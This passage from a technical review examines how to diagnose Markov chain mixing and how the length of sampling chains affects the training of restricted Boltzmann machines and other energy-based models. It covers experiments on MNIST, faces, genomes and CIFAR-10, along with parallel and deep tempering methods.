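### Jumps between modes and round trips

If someone knows where the modes are, counting jumps between them is simpler. Béreux and colleagues project each chain onto the first two principal directions of the data, draw a line between two clusters, count how often the chain crosses it, and average the count over 1,000 chains. Each chain must jump back and forth many times to estimate the relative weights of the modes, but in their clustered datasets, ordinary Gibbs chains rarely jumped even once in 10,000 steps.

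Jumps can also be used to estimate the relaxation time. The number of jumps from A to B, divided by the total number of steps that all the chains spent in A, estimates the switching probability $p_{AB}$, and $p_{BA}$ is estimated the same way. The relaxation time between the modes is $1/(p_{AB}+p_{BA})$, and the equilibrium weight of A is $p_{BA}/(p_{AB}+p_{BA})$. With many short chains, this method can measure a relaxation time much longer than any of the chains. In the two-state chain, 1,000 chains of 200 steps make about 100 jumps, so the estimate of the relaxation time is 1,000 steps with an error of about 10%.

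This works only if the switching probabilities don't depend on how long the chain has been in the mode. A chain near the dividing line can cross it many times without settling in the other mode, which makes the estimated relaxation time too short. Counting a jump only when the chain gets well inside the other mode avoids this. If no chain jumps, the data give only a lower bound on the relaxation time. For example, four runs of 200 steps without a jump rule out, with 95% confidence, switching probabilities above 0.0037 and therefore relaxation times below about 130 steps. This bound doesn't account for modes that haven't been identified.

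Parallel tempering, which swaps configurations between easy and hard versions of a model, provides another check on mixing. Each configuration takes a random walk among these versions, and a round trip takes it from the hardest to the easiest and back. Béreux and colleagues say an advantage of these methods is that one can check thermalization by following this walk. A configuration that returns from the easiest version is usually independent of its earlier mode, so the number of round trips is a rough count of independent samples.

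Even when the swaps work as planned, a round trip takes about 3,000 swap attempts on a ladder of 20 models where a quarter of the swaps between neighbours succeed. If a mode disappears abruptly between two neighbouring models, few configurations get past that point and round trips become rare, so a count near zero is a clear warning. A high count is weaker evidence of good mixing. If the easy model almost never produces a starting point that leads to some modes of the hard model, all the configurations may keep returning to the other modes.

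### The spectral gap from a single path

Researchers can also estimate the spectral gap itself from one long run. For a chain with few states, the simplest estimator builds a transition matrix from the moves observed in that run. Sekimoto and Yasuda also built a transition matrix from observed moves, but they started separate runs from every state.

The run must be long enough to contain many relaxation times, because seeing a slow process happen only twice gives a poor estimate of its rate. In the two-state chain, an error of 10% requires about 100 switches, or 200,000 steps. The run must also visit the rarest states, since any state that the chain seldom leaves can make the gap small. If the rarest state has equilibrium probability $\pi_{\min}$, a run of about $t_{\text{rel}}/\pi_{\min}$ steps, up to logarithmic factors, is enough to estimate the gap within a constant factor. With ten visible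 units, equal probabilities and a relaxation time of 1,000, this is about a million steps. With 784 visible units and the same relaxation time, it is at least $10^{239}$.

For large models, we therefore have to settle for tracking a few chosen statistics. Matsui Smola mentions time-lagged independent component analysis, a method from molecular simulation. It uses the covariance matrix $C_0$ of the statistics at the same step and the matrix $C_1$ of their covariances one step apart. The largest $\lambda$ that solves $C_1a=\lambda C_0a$ is the highest one-step correlation that any weighted sum of the statistics can have. A weighted sum can reveal a slow process that is hard to see in any single statistic. In the chain with a mode and a detail, suppose one statistic is the detail and another is the detail plus 0.1 times the mode, with both variables coded as $\pm1$. The one-step correlation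 of the second statistic is only 0.505. The method picks out the difference between the two statistics, which is proportional to the mode, and returns its one-step correlation of 0.999.

With unlimited data from equilibrium, this estimate never exceeds the true eigenvalue, so it gives a lower bound on the relaxation time. The computation required no longer depends on $\pi_{\min}$, but the guarantee is lost. The run must still contain switches between the modes, and Matsui Smola points out that two pilot runs can agree even when both missed the same region.

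### Limits that apply to every diagnostic

Adding more statistics to the list does not remove the problem. Matsui Smola proves that for any finite list, some chain with the right equilibrium distribution gives the correct average of every statistic on the list at every step without having converged. For example, if a statistic is 0, 1 and 2 in three regions whose true probabilities are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, its average is 1. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 give the same average. In general, $m$ statistics and the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1 impose $m+1$ conditions, so with $m+2$ regions some change in the probabilities always satisfies them all. A chain can start from the changed distribution and, at each step, either stay put or, with a small probability, draw a new state from the true distribution. Every average on the list is then correct at every step, although the distribution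 is still wrong at every finite step.

Real samplers are less pathological than this one, so monitoring the right statistics is very useful. For reversible samplers with a clear separation between slow and fast eigenvectors, Matsui Smola proves that monitoring the slow ones becomes nearly optimal as the run gets longer. However, the slow eigenvectors are hard to find without a chain that already mixes.

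Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel (2010), in *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time*, proved that deciding whether a chain has mixed is hard even for a diagnostic with access to the sampler's code. The diagnostic receives a program that runs one step of the chain, a starting state, a time $t$ and a guarantee that the chain mixes within some longer time $t_{\max}$. It only has to distinguish chains that are clearly within distance 1/4 of equilibrium at time $t$ from chains that are still clearly farther away at a later time $ct$. If $t_{\max}$ is sufficiently larger than $ct$, this is at least as hard as every problem in statistical zero knowledge, a class that researchers believe includes problems no polynomial-time algorithm can solve in general.

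The proof builds a chain similar to the one with two modes. Its state is a number $X$ between 1 and $m$, redrawn at random at every step, and a string $Y$. When $X$ is 1, the chain draws a new $Y$ from one program's output. When $X$ is 2, it draws from another program's output, and otherwise it keeps $Y$. The chain starts with $X=1$. If the two programs have the same output distribution, it is at equilibrium after one step. If they have no outputs in common, its distance from equilibrium after $t$ steps is $\tfrac12(1-2/m)^{t-1}$. When $m=2{,}000$, the factor $1-2/m$ is 0.999, as in the two-state chain. Diagnosing convergence therefore requires deciding whether two programs have the same output distribution, which is a standard hard problem for the class.

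The problem is even harder, coNP-hard, if the chain must be close to equilibrium from every start. Suppose a random walk flips one variable at a time in a logical formula with $n$ variables, and is very unlikely to leave any assignment that satisfies the formula. If no such assignment exists, the walk mixes in about $n\log n$ steps. If one exists, a walk that starts there stays for a long time. With 100 variables, the probability of leaving can be set so that the walk stays for a million steps on average, compared with several hundred steps to mix when no satisfying assignment exists. A walk that starts elsewhere would almost never reach the satisfying assignment, so its output would not reveal the slow mixing. Without any guarantee on the mixing time, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

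These theorems cover arbitrary chains, and Bhatnagar and colleagues designed their chains to hide the obstacle. The sticky assignment has negligible probability at equilibrium, so a model's samples would be fine without it. The modes of a trained RBM have more probability, and one can tell from the data where many of them should be. Nobody has proved that diagnosing an RBM trained on real data is this hard, but the theorems rule out an efficient test that works for every sampler, unless problems that researchers believe are hard turn out to be easy.

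## Training experiments that vary the number of sampling steps

Between 2019 and 2023, four studies either trained energy-based models with chains of different lengths or sampled trained models for much longer than in training. In the most systematic comparison, Decelle and colleagues (2021) trained the same RBM with chains of $k$ steps, for $k$ from 10 to 10,000, and found that its mixing time grew throughout training. Once the mixing time exceeded $k$, the best samples appeared after about $k$ sampling steps, and longer sampling made the samples worse.

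### One RBM, six chain lengths

The main experiment used the first 10,000 MNIST images, reduced to black and white, and RBMs with 500 hidden units. Each run made about 200,000 parameter updates at a learning rate of 0.01, with 500 images and 500 Markov chains per update. The chains started from noise at every update and ran for 10, 50, 100, 500, 1,000 or 10,000 steps. On one graphics card, training took less than an hour with the shortest chains and about two days with the longest.

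Decelle and colleagues started the chains from random noise because noise contains no information about the data, and because the same procedure can then draw new samples from the finished model. They saved each model at many stages of training, ran 1,000 chains from noise on every saved copy, and scored the images as the chains ran. The experiment varied the chain length in training, the number of updates, and the number of sampling steps used to generate images.

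Several scores compared the generated images with real ones. Some measured errors in particular statistics, such as the covariances between pixels or the power spectrum. Another mixed 1,000 real and 1,000 generated images and counted how often an image's nearest neighbour came from its own group. If the two groups are indistinguishable, this happens half of the time. If the model only copies training images, it almost never happens. If the model draws only vertical ones, the nearest neighbour of a generated image is nearly always another generated image.

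Another score used the file compressor gzip. A set of images that is half real and half generated should compress to the same size as a set of real ones. A larger file means the generated images are too disordered, and a smaller one means they lack variety.

Decelle and colleagues also computed the log-likelihood of the data, estimating the normalizing constant $Z$ by annealed importance sampling. The method starts from coin flips, moves to the trained model through 10,000 to 100,000 intermediate temperatures, and multiplies the probability ratios between neighbouring temperatures.

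### When the mixing time overtakes k

For about the first 1,000 updates, the models produced images no better than those from an untrained model. The chains mixed quickly during this period, so even ten steps were enough to thermalize them. As the models learned the digits, the thermalization time grew and exceeded one chain length after another.

| Steps per update | Updates after which the chains were too short |
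|---|---|
| 10 | about 1,000 |
| 500 | about 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 100,000 |

Training needed chains about 50 times as long to stay near equilibrium for 10,000 updates instead of 1,000. For 100,000 updates, it needed chains about 20 times as long as those for 10,000. The total number of sampling steps therefore rose by a factor of about 500 and then about 200. If the trend continued, a million updates would need chains of about 200,000 steps.

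The autocorrelation time, which Decelle and colleagues call the mixing time, reached roughly 1,000 steps in their best-trained models. They could measure it properly only in models trained with 10,000 steps per update. Models trained with short chains relaxed so slowly that most had not reached equilibrium after 100,000 sampling steps.

One experiment compared two models after about 40,600 updates, one trained with 10,000 sampling steps and the other with ten. For each model, the sampler ran for a waiting time, and then the experiment measured how quickly the chains forgot their current state. For the model trained with 10,000 steps, this speed no longer depended on the waiting time once that was above 500 steps, so the chains were at equilibrium. For the model trained with ten steps, the chains forgot more slowly the longer they had already run, for every waiting time tested. Physicists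 call this aging, and it is typical of spin glasses, which are disordered magnets that never settle on any practical time scale.

Short training chains can make a model slower to sample, which makes the chains even less adequate, as in the Gaussian model with a narrow start.

### The best samples come after k steps

Sample quality improved with the number of sampling steps and then stayed constant in models trained near equilibrium. In models trained with chains that were too short, it peaked and then fell. For every $k$ from 10 to 10,000, the peak for the oldest model came at about $k$ steps. The different scores gave the same position for the peak, and the gzip score also crossed zero there.

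After nearly 200,000 updates with 100 sampling steps each, one model produced a varied set of digits in 118 steps from noise. With much longer sampling, almost all of the images were vertical 1s. Chains that started from real digits moved away from them and also ended at vertical 1s, so vertical 1s dominated the equilibrium distribution.

Decelle and colleagues call this a memory of the training length. The theorems on short chains predict it, because samples match the data's generalized moments only if they are generated by repeating the training procedure. In the experiment, the effect was absent while $k$ exceeded the thermalization time and appeared at about the point in training when that time overtook $k$. This timing is strong evidence that the peak comes from insufficient mixing and not from a general weakness of RBMs.

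Two other findings were less predictable. First, for the model trained with 100 steps per update, the images at the peak kept improving with further updates, even after the log-likelihood of the data had stopped rising. Second, the quality of the images at the peak hardly depended on $k$. The model trained with ten steps produced digits about as good as those from the model trained with 10,000, provided that its sampler was stopped at the right time.

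### High likelihood without digits

Decelle and colleagues also trained RBMs with contrastive divergence (CD) and persistent contrastive divergence (PCD). They then sampled these models from noise for up to 100,000 steps and compared the images with the log-likelihoods.

| Training with 10 steps per update | Log-likelihood of the data | Images drawn from noise |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive divergence | high | no digits at any time |
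| Persistent chains | very high, comparable to training with 10,000 steps | good digits after very long sampling, with too many zeros |
| Random starts | low | good digits after 10 steps, mostly ones after long sampling |

The model trained from random starts has the lowest log-likelihood of these models, although it drew decent digits a thousand times faster than the others. The low score is correct because log-likelihood measures the equilibrium distribution, which for this model consists largely of images of the digit 1.

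CD can score well even if its model generates mostly poor samples, because the log-likelihood depends only on the probability of the data. It falls very slowly as the model gives probability to other images. Consider a model that assigns 99% of its probability to meaningless patterns and distributes the remaining 1% over digits as well as possible. About 99 out of 100 of its samples would be meaningless, but its log-likelihood would be only $\ln 100\approx4.6$ below that of a model with all its probability on digits. This difference is small compared with the score of a model that gives every 784-pixel image the same probability, which is $-543$.

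In the model trained by CD with 100 steps, chains that started at a real digit stayed close to it for about 3,000 steps and then moved to patterns that were not digits. Chains that started from noise almost never reached a digit. This behavior shows the danger of false modes far from the data, which Hinton recognized when he proposed CD.

Contrastive divergence (CD) worked well with 1,000 steps, about the longest autocorrelation time that Decelle and colleagues measured. They suggest that 1,000 steps were enough for the chains to forget their starting points early in training, when the data are poor starting points, and that the data were already good starting points later on. Drawing equilibrium samples from the trained model still took a very long time.

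The likelihood of the generated images is a more useful warning sign. In models trained near equilibrium, it rises to the value for the real data and stays there. In the other models, it passes that value after about $k$ steps and keeps rising, because the chains move to images that have far higher probability under the model than any real digit.

### Clothes, faces and genomes

Decelle and colleagues trained on most of their additional image sets only with 100 steps from noise. The best samples again came at about 100 steps. After much longer sampling, a model trained on clothing produced mostly trousers and shoes, and a model trained on faces produced increasingly dark ones. These runs show that the peak in sample quality also occurs with images other than digits, but they give little evidence of how it moves with $k$. Decelle and colleagues did vary $k$ (50, 100 and 500) on black-and-white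 faces of 128 by 128 pixels. They found the peak near $k$ each time, except when they measured quality by the power spectrum, which they consider unsuitable for such images.

The most extreme result came from an RBM trained on human genome data, with 805 visible units, one per genome position, and 100 hidden units. Up to about 3,000 updates, all chain lengths above 10 gave practically the same model, so the relaxation time was probably between 10 and 50 steps. The relaxation time then rose abruptly, and no later model reached equilibrium even with 10,000 steps per update. On MNIST, chains of that length were long enough for about 100,000 updates.

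The genomes form separate clusters, and Decelle and colleagues attribute the jump to chains trapped in them. Samples from a model trained with 100 steps had not yet spread over the clusters after 10 steps, covered them well after 100, and had collected in a small part of the data's range after 1,000. Random-start training therefore still gave a good generator at $k$ steps, even though no practical chain length would have given a good equilibrium distribution on this data.

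### Neural-network energies and images from noise

Nijkamp and colleagues had already seen the same pattern in energies computed by convolutional networks, which are neural networks designed for images. In *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, they trained such networks on digits, flowers, faces and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Each update used 100 Langevin steps from uniform noise, and 100 steps from fresh noise then produced realistic, varied images. To do this, they left out the random part of the Langevin step, so the sampler simply descended the energy surface, although keeping a small amount of this randomness seemed to improve the images.

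Longer runs made the images oversaturated and gave them much lower energy than any real photograph. The same happened with earlier models from other groups, including one trained on ImageNet. Those groups had presented short-run samples as approximate samples from their models.

Training makes the energy just steep enough for the chain to travel the typical distance between a noise image and a real one in the available steps. Doubling the number of steps therefore halves the slope and leaves the chain no closer to equilibrium. The measurements in *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model* roughly agree with this. Between 5 and 100 steps, the average slope fell by a factor of 16, but the slope times the number of steps rose only from 39 to 49.

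The average energies of real and sampled images stay close during training whether or not the chains are near equilibrium, so training looks stable in both cases to someone who watches only the difference between them. This happens because the updates make the energy function steeper when the sampled images have higher energy than the real ones, which leads the next samples to lower energies, and make it flatter when the sampled images have lower energy.

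### How image quality depends on the chain length

The short-run study also varied the number of steps from 5 to 100 on CIFAR-10. It scored the images by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares how an image classifier's internal features are distributed for real and generated images. A lower FID is better, and it fell from 213 with 5 steps to 63.8 with 100.

Part of this improvement comes from differences in the random noise added to the training photographs. Training with few steps was stable only if the researchers added more noise, and noisier photographs make worse targets. They also trained with 100 steps at several noise levels, so runs with different numbers of steps can be compared at equal noise.

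| Standard deviation of the added noise | FID with fewer steps | FID with 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 182.5 (10 steps) | 132.5 |
| 0.05 | 92.1 (25 steps) | 83.2 |
| 0.04 | 68.3 (50 steps) | 65.7 |
| 0.03 | 65.4 (75 steps) | 63.8 |

Going from 10 steps to 100 improves the FID by 119 points. About 50 of these come from the longer chains at the same noise level, and the other 69 from the lower noise that longer chains allow. Beyond 50 steps, the gain at equal noise is small. But in the RBMs, even ten steps were enough to generate good digits, so the chain length that a good generator needs depends on the model and the data.

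A larger network with 100 sampling steps reached an FID of 23.0 on celebrity faces, compared with 32.7 for DCGAN, an early generative adversarial network, and 79.1 for a variational autoencoder. These were fairly weak baselines even in 2019, and diffusion models have since become the standard for generating realistic images.

Because short chains do not mix, their output depends strongly on the noise they start from. Nijkamp and colleagues used this to interpolate between two faces by interpolating between their starting noises, and to find a starting noise that reproduces a given photograph. Neither is possible with a chain that has reached equilibrium, because its output no longer depends on where it started.

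### Settings under which long runs stay realistic

*On the Anatomy* also reports the first convolutional energies whose long-run samples still looked like photographs. Training them required several changes at once:

- **Noise.** The Langevin steps included their random part, with a standard deviation of about 0.015 per step for pixel values between $-1$ and 1. In the notation used earlier, the step size $\eta$ is about 0.00011.
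- **Starting points.** The program kept 10,000 persistent images, started them from noise, and ran 100 of them for 500 steps at each update. With fresh noise at every update, it needed about 20,000 steps.
- **Optimizer.** Plain stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.0005 replaced Adam, a popular optimizer that seemed to interfere with convergence. Higher learning rates also led to models that fell apart in long runs.

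The figure of 20,000 steps is plausible, because a pixel moved by noise alone would need about 18,000 steps of this size to drift a typical distance of 2, the full width of its range.

When the sampling noise was too small, chains started from the data or from earlier chains easily moved downhill to lower energies than the real images had, and training flattened the energy until it was constant everywhere. With enough noise, the samples stay realistic only if the energy has the right shape around real images.

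*On the Anatomy* uses "convergent" more loosely than the theorems do. Nijkamp and colleagues count a long chain from the data or from a persistent start as approximately converged even if it cannot cross between modes. Their test therefore shows that the images within each mode stay realistic, but not that the modes have the right weights. Errors in those weights take the longest to disappear.

### A model with known answers

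In 2023, Agoritsas and colleagues tested their theorems on two models. The first was the convolutional network from *On the Anatomy*, trained on CIFAR-10 with 150 Langevin steps from noise. Its samples had the best FID after 150 sampling steps.

Their second test examined how the parameters change. They drew data from an Ising model on a 7 by 7 grid, with a coupling of 0.44 between neighbours and none between other pairs. This coupling puts the model just above the critical temperature, where distant units become correlated. They then trained a Boltzmann machine on the data and compared its couplings with the true ones, which is impossible for photographs or genomes because their true couplings are unknown. Chains started from uniformly random states, and training lasted 100,000 updates.

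When a model was trained with 5 steps per update, the error in the correlations was lowest after 5 sampling steps, as predicted. Early in training, the error for each principal direction was lowest at a different time, and these times gradually converged on 5. By the end of training, a model trained with one step per update produced samples as good as those from a model trained with 50, as measured by the pairwise correlations, which training matches, and by the correlations among four neighbouring units and the gzip score, which training does not match.

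Training with a single sampling step gave very poor couplings, but training with two or more steps gave couplings that still carried useful information about the true model.

This can happen with just three units in a row. Suppose the true coupling is 0.44 for both neighbouring pairs, and a model is trained with a single Gibbs sweep that starts from coin flips and redraws units 1, 2 and 3 in this order. When the sweep redraws unit 2, unit 3 is still a coin flip and adds noise, so training makes the coupling between units 1 and 2 stronger, 0.52, to produce the right correlation. The other couplings come out right. The samples after one sweep have exactly the right distribution, since pairwise correlations determine the whole distribution of three units without biases. But at equilibrium, the correlation between units 1 and 2 would be 0.48 instead of 0.41. With two sweeps, unit 3 already has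 the right relation to unit 2 when the second sweep begins, and training recovers the true couplings exactly.

The grid is larger and needs more sweeps for exact results, but the example shows why good samples are not evidence of good parameters. It also shows that the second step can make so much difference because, when mixing is fast, the first sweep removes most of the influence of the coin flips. The grid has only 49 units and no separated clusters like those in the genome data, so the result does not show that two steps are enough elsewhere.

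### What persistent chains achieve

PCD is the usual compromise between short chains and equilibrium, and it largely worked in these experiments. In the RBMs of Decelle and colleagues, the persistent chains stayed close to equilibrium throughout training because the parameters changed slowly. The models showed almost no memory of $k$, even when $k$ was small. With 100 or more steps per update, they appeared to end in a good equilibrium regime, and their samples improved as $k$ grew. In the convolutional networks, persistent chains cut the number of steps needed for realistic long runs from about 20,000 to 500.

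The same experiments also showed its limits:

1. Sampling is slow. A model trained with 100 persistent steps needed at least 10,000 steps from noise to produce good digits that no longer depended on the start.
2. The samples were worse than those from random-start training stopped at $k$ steps. According to the main comparison on MNIST, PCD needed about 1,000 steps per update to match random starts with 10. On another score, it took PCD with 1,000 steps to match random starts with 50, which trained 20 times faster.
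3. With small $k$, the best samples even got worse as training went on.

Decelle and colleagues did not measure the mixing time of the PCD models, and they say that one should do so before concluding that the models were at equilibrium. They also used a single learning rate, 0.01. The performance of PCD depends on how fast the parameters move compared with the chains, so a lower rate might have helped PCD with 10 steps, though it would have required more updates. The experiment therefore cannot show whether PCD itself is limited or only PCD at this learning rate.

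The general guarantees are no stronger, since the error bound of Valsecchi Oliva and colleagues covers only models with a single mode.

### Results since 2024

Later work has mostly confirmed the central finding, usually while answering other questions. In 2024, Béreux and colleagues again reported that mixing times in RBMs are short at first and then increase, and blamed non-convergent chains for most of the difficulties of training RBMs. Bachtis and colleagues used persistent chains with 100 steps to avoid the rise and fall in sample quality. They also saw the cascade of transitions with 10-step chains started from the data or from noise, so the sequence of early learning seems to be robust to chain length, even though the final equilibrium distribution is not.

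In the most direct replication, Tulinski and colleagues (2026) trained Potts models on protein families. Potts models are Boltzmann machines whose variables can take more than two values. With a single persistent chain and too few sweeps per update, the largest eigenvalue of the couplings grew beyond its equilibrium value. The overshoot disappeared when they used many chains, still with a single sweep. They say this agrees with standard practice on these proteins, which uses about 500 chains and shows no visible effect of short sampling.

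A single persistent chain gives a very noisy average, so part of the apparent effect of short sampling in the earlier results may come from using too few chains. More chains cannot help random-start training in the same way, because they reduce the noise in the $k$-step average but not its bias. Decelle and colleagues used 500 chains and still saw a clear memory of $k$ from random starts.

*Thermodynamic Regulation of Finite-Time Gibbs Training in Energy-Based Models* (2026) criticizes keeping $k$ and the sampling temperature constant while the energy changes. It describes a "freezing" of the sampler during RBM training and argues that the problem extends to all energy-based models trained with short chains. *Conditioned quantum-assisted deep generative surrogate for particle-calorimeter interactions* (2024), which uses an RBM in particle physics, similarly notes that the number of Gibbs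 steps must increase during training to keep the RBM at equilibrium.

### Are short chains acceptable?

Short chains can be a good choice for researchers who want a generator. Training takes little computation, sampling uses the same number of steps as each training chain, and the results can be better than those of training that uses far more computation. In this view, the energy only steers the chain, and it does not matter that its equilibrium distribution is wrong. Agoritsas and colleagues compare such models to diffusion models, which also learn a process of fixed length that turns noise into data. *Generative modeling through internal high-dimensional chaotic activity* starts from this idea and explores what other dynamics, run for a fixed time, could generate data.

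The case against short-chain training concerns the other uses of an energy-based model. People compare the energies of two configurations to decide which is more probable, read the couplings as interactions between genes or amino acids, or add two energies to combine two models. All of these uses treat the energy as a description of the data. After short-chain training, the energy describes the data only when sampled from a particular start for a particular number of steps, and no one has a rule for adding two energies that each depend on their own start and number of steps. In *On the Anatomy*, Nijkamp and colleagues could map which flower images lie in the same valley of the energy only with a model that still produced realistic images in long sampling runs.

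Hardly any of these researchers take one side without reservation. Nijkamp and colleagues proposed discarding the energy but say they ultimately want to learn valid energy-based models. Decelle and colleagues recommend random starts and a small $k$ for generating samples, and a large or increasing $k$ for learning the equilibrium distribution. Agoritsas and colleagues do not rule out interpreting the parameters but advise caution.

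The main disagreement is about how much information survives in the parameters, and there is little evidence on it. Only the Ising test compared learned couplings with true ones, and it used 49 units at a temperature where Gibbs sampling still works reasonably well. The MNIST experiment shows that an equilibrium distribution can be badly wrong, since nearly all of its samples were ones, but nobody knows the "true" weights of an RBM for digits to compare with the learned ones. A test on clustered data with known couplings would be more informative, because chains are furthest from equilibrium on such data and the interpretation of the couplings matters most there.

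A model trained with $k$ sampling steps can be tested by running chains from noise and from the data for much longer than $k$ steps. If the samples drift away from the data, the distribution defined by the model's parameters does not match the data's, even if the samples at $k$ steps are good.

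## Experiments that change or remove the sampler

If slow mixing spoils training, a sampler that mixes faster should give a better model for the same amount of computation. The usual way to speed up mixing is to run extra copies of the model that are easier to sample and pass configurations from them to the model being trained. On small datasets with separate clusters, this has made training succeed where it had failed. However, few of the comparisons use equal amounts of computation, and the methods that work without any chain need more data.

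### Parallel tempering

Multiplying a model's energy by an inverse temperature $\beta$ between 0 and 1 flattens its distribution. At $\beta=1$ it is the model itself, and at $\beta=0$ every configuration is equally probable. Parallel tempering runs one chain at each of several values of $\beta$, called a ladder, and repeats the following round:

1. Run a few Gibbs steps in every chain, each at its own $\beta$.
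2. Pair up neighbouring chains. Call their configurations $x$, at $\beta$, and $x'$, at the lower value $\beta'$.
3. Exchange $x$ and $x'$ with probability $\min\left(1,\,e^{(\beta-\beta')(E(x)-E(x'))}\right)$.
4. Use the configuration of the chain at $\beta=1$ to update the parameters.

The swap rule is a Metropolis-Hastings test on the pair of chains. The normalizing constants cancel, and the chain at $\beta=1$ still has the model as its equilibrium distribution. Suppose the chain at $\beta=1$ has energy $-100$ and a chain at $\beta'=0.9$ has energy $-80$. They swap with probability $e^{-2}\approx0.14$. If the chain at $\beta'=0.9$ had the lower energy, they would always swap. Chains at low $\beta$ cross barriers easily, so swaps can pass configurations from distant modes to the chain at $\beta=1$, which would be unlikely to reach them by itself.

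Neighbouring chains in the ladder must be close enough in $\beta$ to have similar energies. If the energy has a standard deviation of 30 at every $\beta$, a spacing of 1/30 makes the average exponent in the swap rule about $-1$, so the ladder needs about 30 chains. The standard deviation typically grows as the square root of the number of units, so the number of chains needed does too.

*Adaptive Parallel Tempering for Stochastic Maximum Likelihood Learning of RBMs* (Desjardins, Courville and Bengio, 2010) tested parallel tempering on data designed to trap a Gibbs sampler. Each training example was a copy of one of five random 28 by 28 pixel images with some pixels flipped. The flip probability ranged from 0.01% to 5.4%, depending on the image. The RBM had only 10 hidden units, so its likelihood could be computed exactly. When trained with plain persistent chains, the RBM learned nothing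 useful and diverged. With parallel tempering, the likelihood improved as the number of chains increased from 10 to 20 to 50.

They also adjusted the ladder automatically during training. The program recorded whether each configuration had last visited the hot end or the cold end, moved the temperatures towards the places where configurations got stuck, and added a chain when swaps became too rare. This version ended with 20 chains and beat the fixed ladder of 50, but the bookkeeping meant it needed about as much computation. The place where configurations got stuck moved during training, so nobody could have set a good ladder in advance.

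### Why a temperature ladder can stall

A small change in temperature can abruptly move most of the probability from one mode to another, as in an earlier example. The five-image data contain two such modes, a narrow one with 0.01% flips and a wide one with 5.4% flips, which have almost equal probability in the data. In a perfect model of these data, the wide mode has about 5 times the probability of the narrow one at $\beta=0.99$ and about 80 million times at $\beta=0.9$.

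Swaps only move configurations that some chain has already reached. The chains at $\beta=0.9$ and below almost never visit the narrow mode, so they can't pass its configurations to the cold chain. The chains close to $\beta=1$ do give the mode a fair share of the probability, but the barrier around it is almost as high for them as for the model itself. Adding chains near the transition makes swaps more frequent but doesn't make the narrow mode easier to find. Béreux and colleagues argue that such abrupt transitions are to be expected whenever high-dimensional data lie near a low-dimensional surface, which they think is common.

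Later work still uses temperature ladders where the modes are less lopsided. *Enhancing Gradient-based Discrete Sampling via Parallel Tempering* (2025) adds one to a sampler guided by the energy's gradient and starts every chain in the most probable mode of an RBM. The tempered sampler escaped that mode, while a well-tuned sampler without tempering stayed trapped. The reference samples came from block Gibbs sampling, which is reliable only if it mixes. It probably did mix here, because these RBMs had trained for only one epoch. *Learning constructive models of emergent systems* (2026) uses a ladder of evenly spaced inverse temperatures to train a layered Potts model on aligned sequences.

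### Ladders made of trained models

*Deep Tempering* (Desjardins, Luo and colleagues, 2014) replaces the heated copies in the ladder with a second RBM stacked on top of the one being trained. The upper RBM's visible units correspond to the lower RBM's hidden units, and the upper RBM trains on the hidden states that the data produce. A swap exchanges the lower RBM's hidden configuration with the upper RBM's visible configuration, and the lower RBM then redraws its visible units. An acceptance test like the one above keeps the lower RBM's equilibrium distribution correct.

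The gain comes from an observation about stacked RBMs, that Gibbs sampling in the upper layers moves between modes far more easily than in the bottom layer. On the five-image data, with batches of five examples, Desjardins and colleagues reported these average log-likelihoods for a bottom RBM with 10 hidden units:

| Sampler used in training | What it runs | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent Gibbs chains | the RBM alone | −329.6 |
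| Parallel tempering | about 50 temperatures | about −175 |
| Parallel tempering, adaptive | 20 temperatures | about −150 |
| Deep tempering | 2 RBMs | −120.4 |
| Coupled adaptive simulated tempering | 100 tempered chains for each ordinary one | −110.5 |

If the flip probabilities and weights were those of the 2010 experiment, the true distribution would score about −79. Deep tempering used 10 chains and the best method used 505, so a comparison at equal computation strongly favours deep tempering. Even with deep tempering, the stack of two RBMs diverged when the learning rate was ten times higher, though a stack of three was less prone to diverge. The upper RBMs learn from the data rather than from the lower model, so swaps supply configurations from modes that the data support. Desjardins and colleagues warn that these swaps may not help a chain leave a false mode.

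A configuration in a stack of four RBMs needs at least three rounds to get from the top to the bottom, because each round moves it by at most one level. Sekimoto and Yasuda removed this delay with a sampler that goes up the stack and back down in one step. Starting from the bottom RBM, it draws the hidden units and attempts a swap with the RBM above, then repeats this up to the top. It runs one Gibbs step there, and on the way down it attempts each swap again and redraws the visible units at every level. If the bottom RBM's swaps all fail, that RBM still gets an ordinary Gibbs step. An older method, tempered transitions, also makes a round trip, but it accepts or rejects the whole trip at the end, and a rejection leaves the chain where it was.

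They tested it on six datasets. The training RBM had 100 hidden units, the three auxiliary RBMs had 50, 25 and 12, and each update used one step. One dataset was the 10-unit example in which they had seen the second eigenvalue approach 1. Two were artificial datasets with 25 units, one with two clusters and the other with five. The remaining three were classic sets of measurements of irises, wines and wheat seeds, converted to binary variables.

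On the 10-unit data, the late fall in likelihood shrank with more auxiliary RBMs, and it shrank more with the round trip than with deep tempering. With three auxiliary RBMs and the round trip, training looked stable. On the five clustered datasets, the round trip gave a log-likelihood comparable to or better than that of Gibbs sampling and deep tempering. On the four datasets with 25 visible units or fewer, where the total variation distance to the trained model could also be computed, the median distance fell faster with the round trip than with either alternative.

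These curves are plotted against steps rather than computation. A round trip uses every weight in the stack twice, and a Gibbs step uses every weight in a single RBM twice. With these layer sizes, the stack has between two and eight times as many weights as the training RBM, and a round trip also includes six swap tests. Plain Gibbs sampling with several steps per update would have been a fairer comparison. The comparison with deep tempering is roughly fair, because deep tempering also updates all four RBMs in each round. The distances were also measured from a single starting configuration, on stacks trained with the round-trip sampler.

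### Starting from the principal components

An RBM learns the main directions of its data in a series of transitions at which mixing slows sharply. Béreux and colleagues skip the first of these transitions by solving for the beginning of training directly. They restrict the weight matrix to the first few principal directions of the data, so the energy depends only on a configuration's projections onto them. The model's distribution is then determined by two to four numbers, so a program can tabulate it on a grid and sample from it without a Markov chain. The program generates a configuration by drawing the projections from the table and then drawing each visible unit independently.

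Two changes make finding the weights a convex problem. The first replaces each hidden unit's term $\log\cosh(z)$ in the energy with $|z|-\log2$, which is accurate for large $|z|$. The second fixes a large set of candidate hidden units in advance, leaving only how strongly each one counts to be learned. The grid limits the method to about four directions, because with 100 points per direction, four directions need 100 million cells and five need ten billion.

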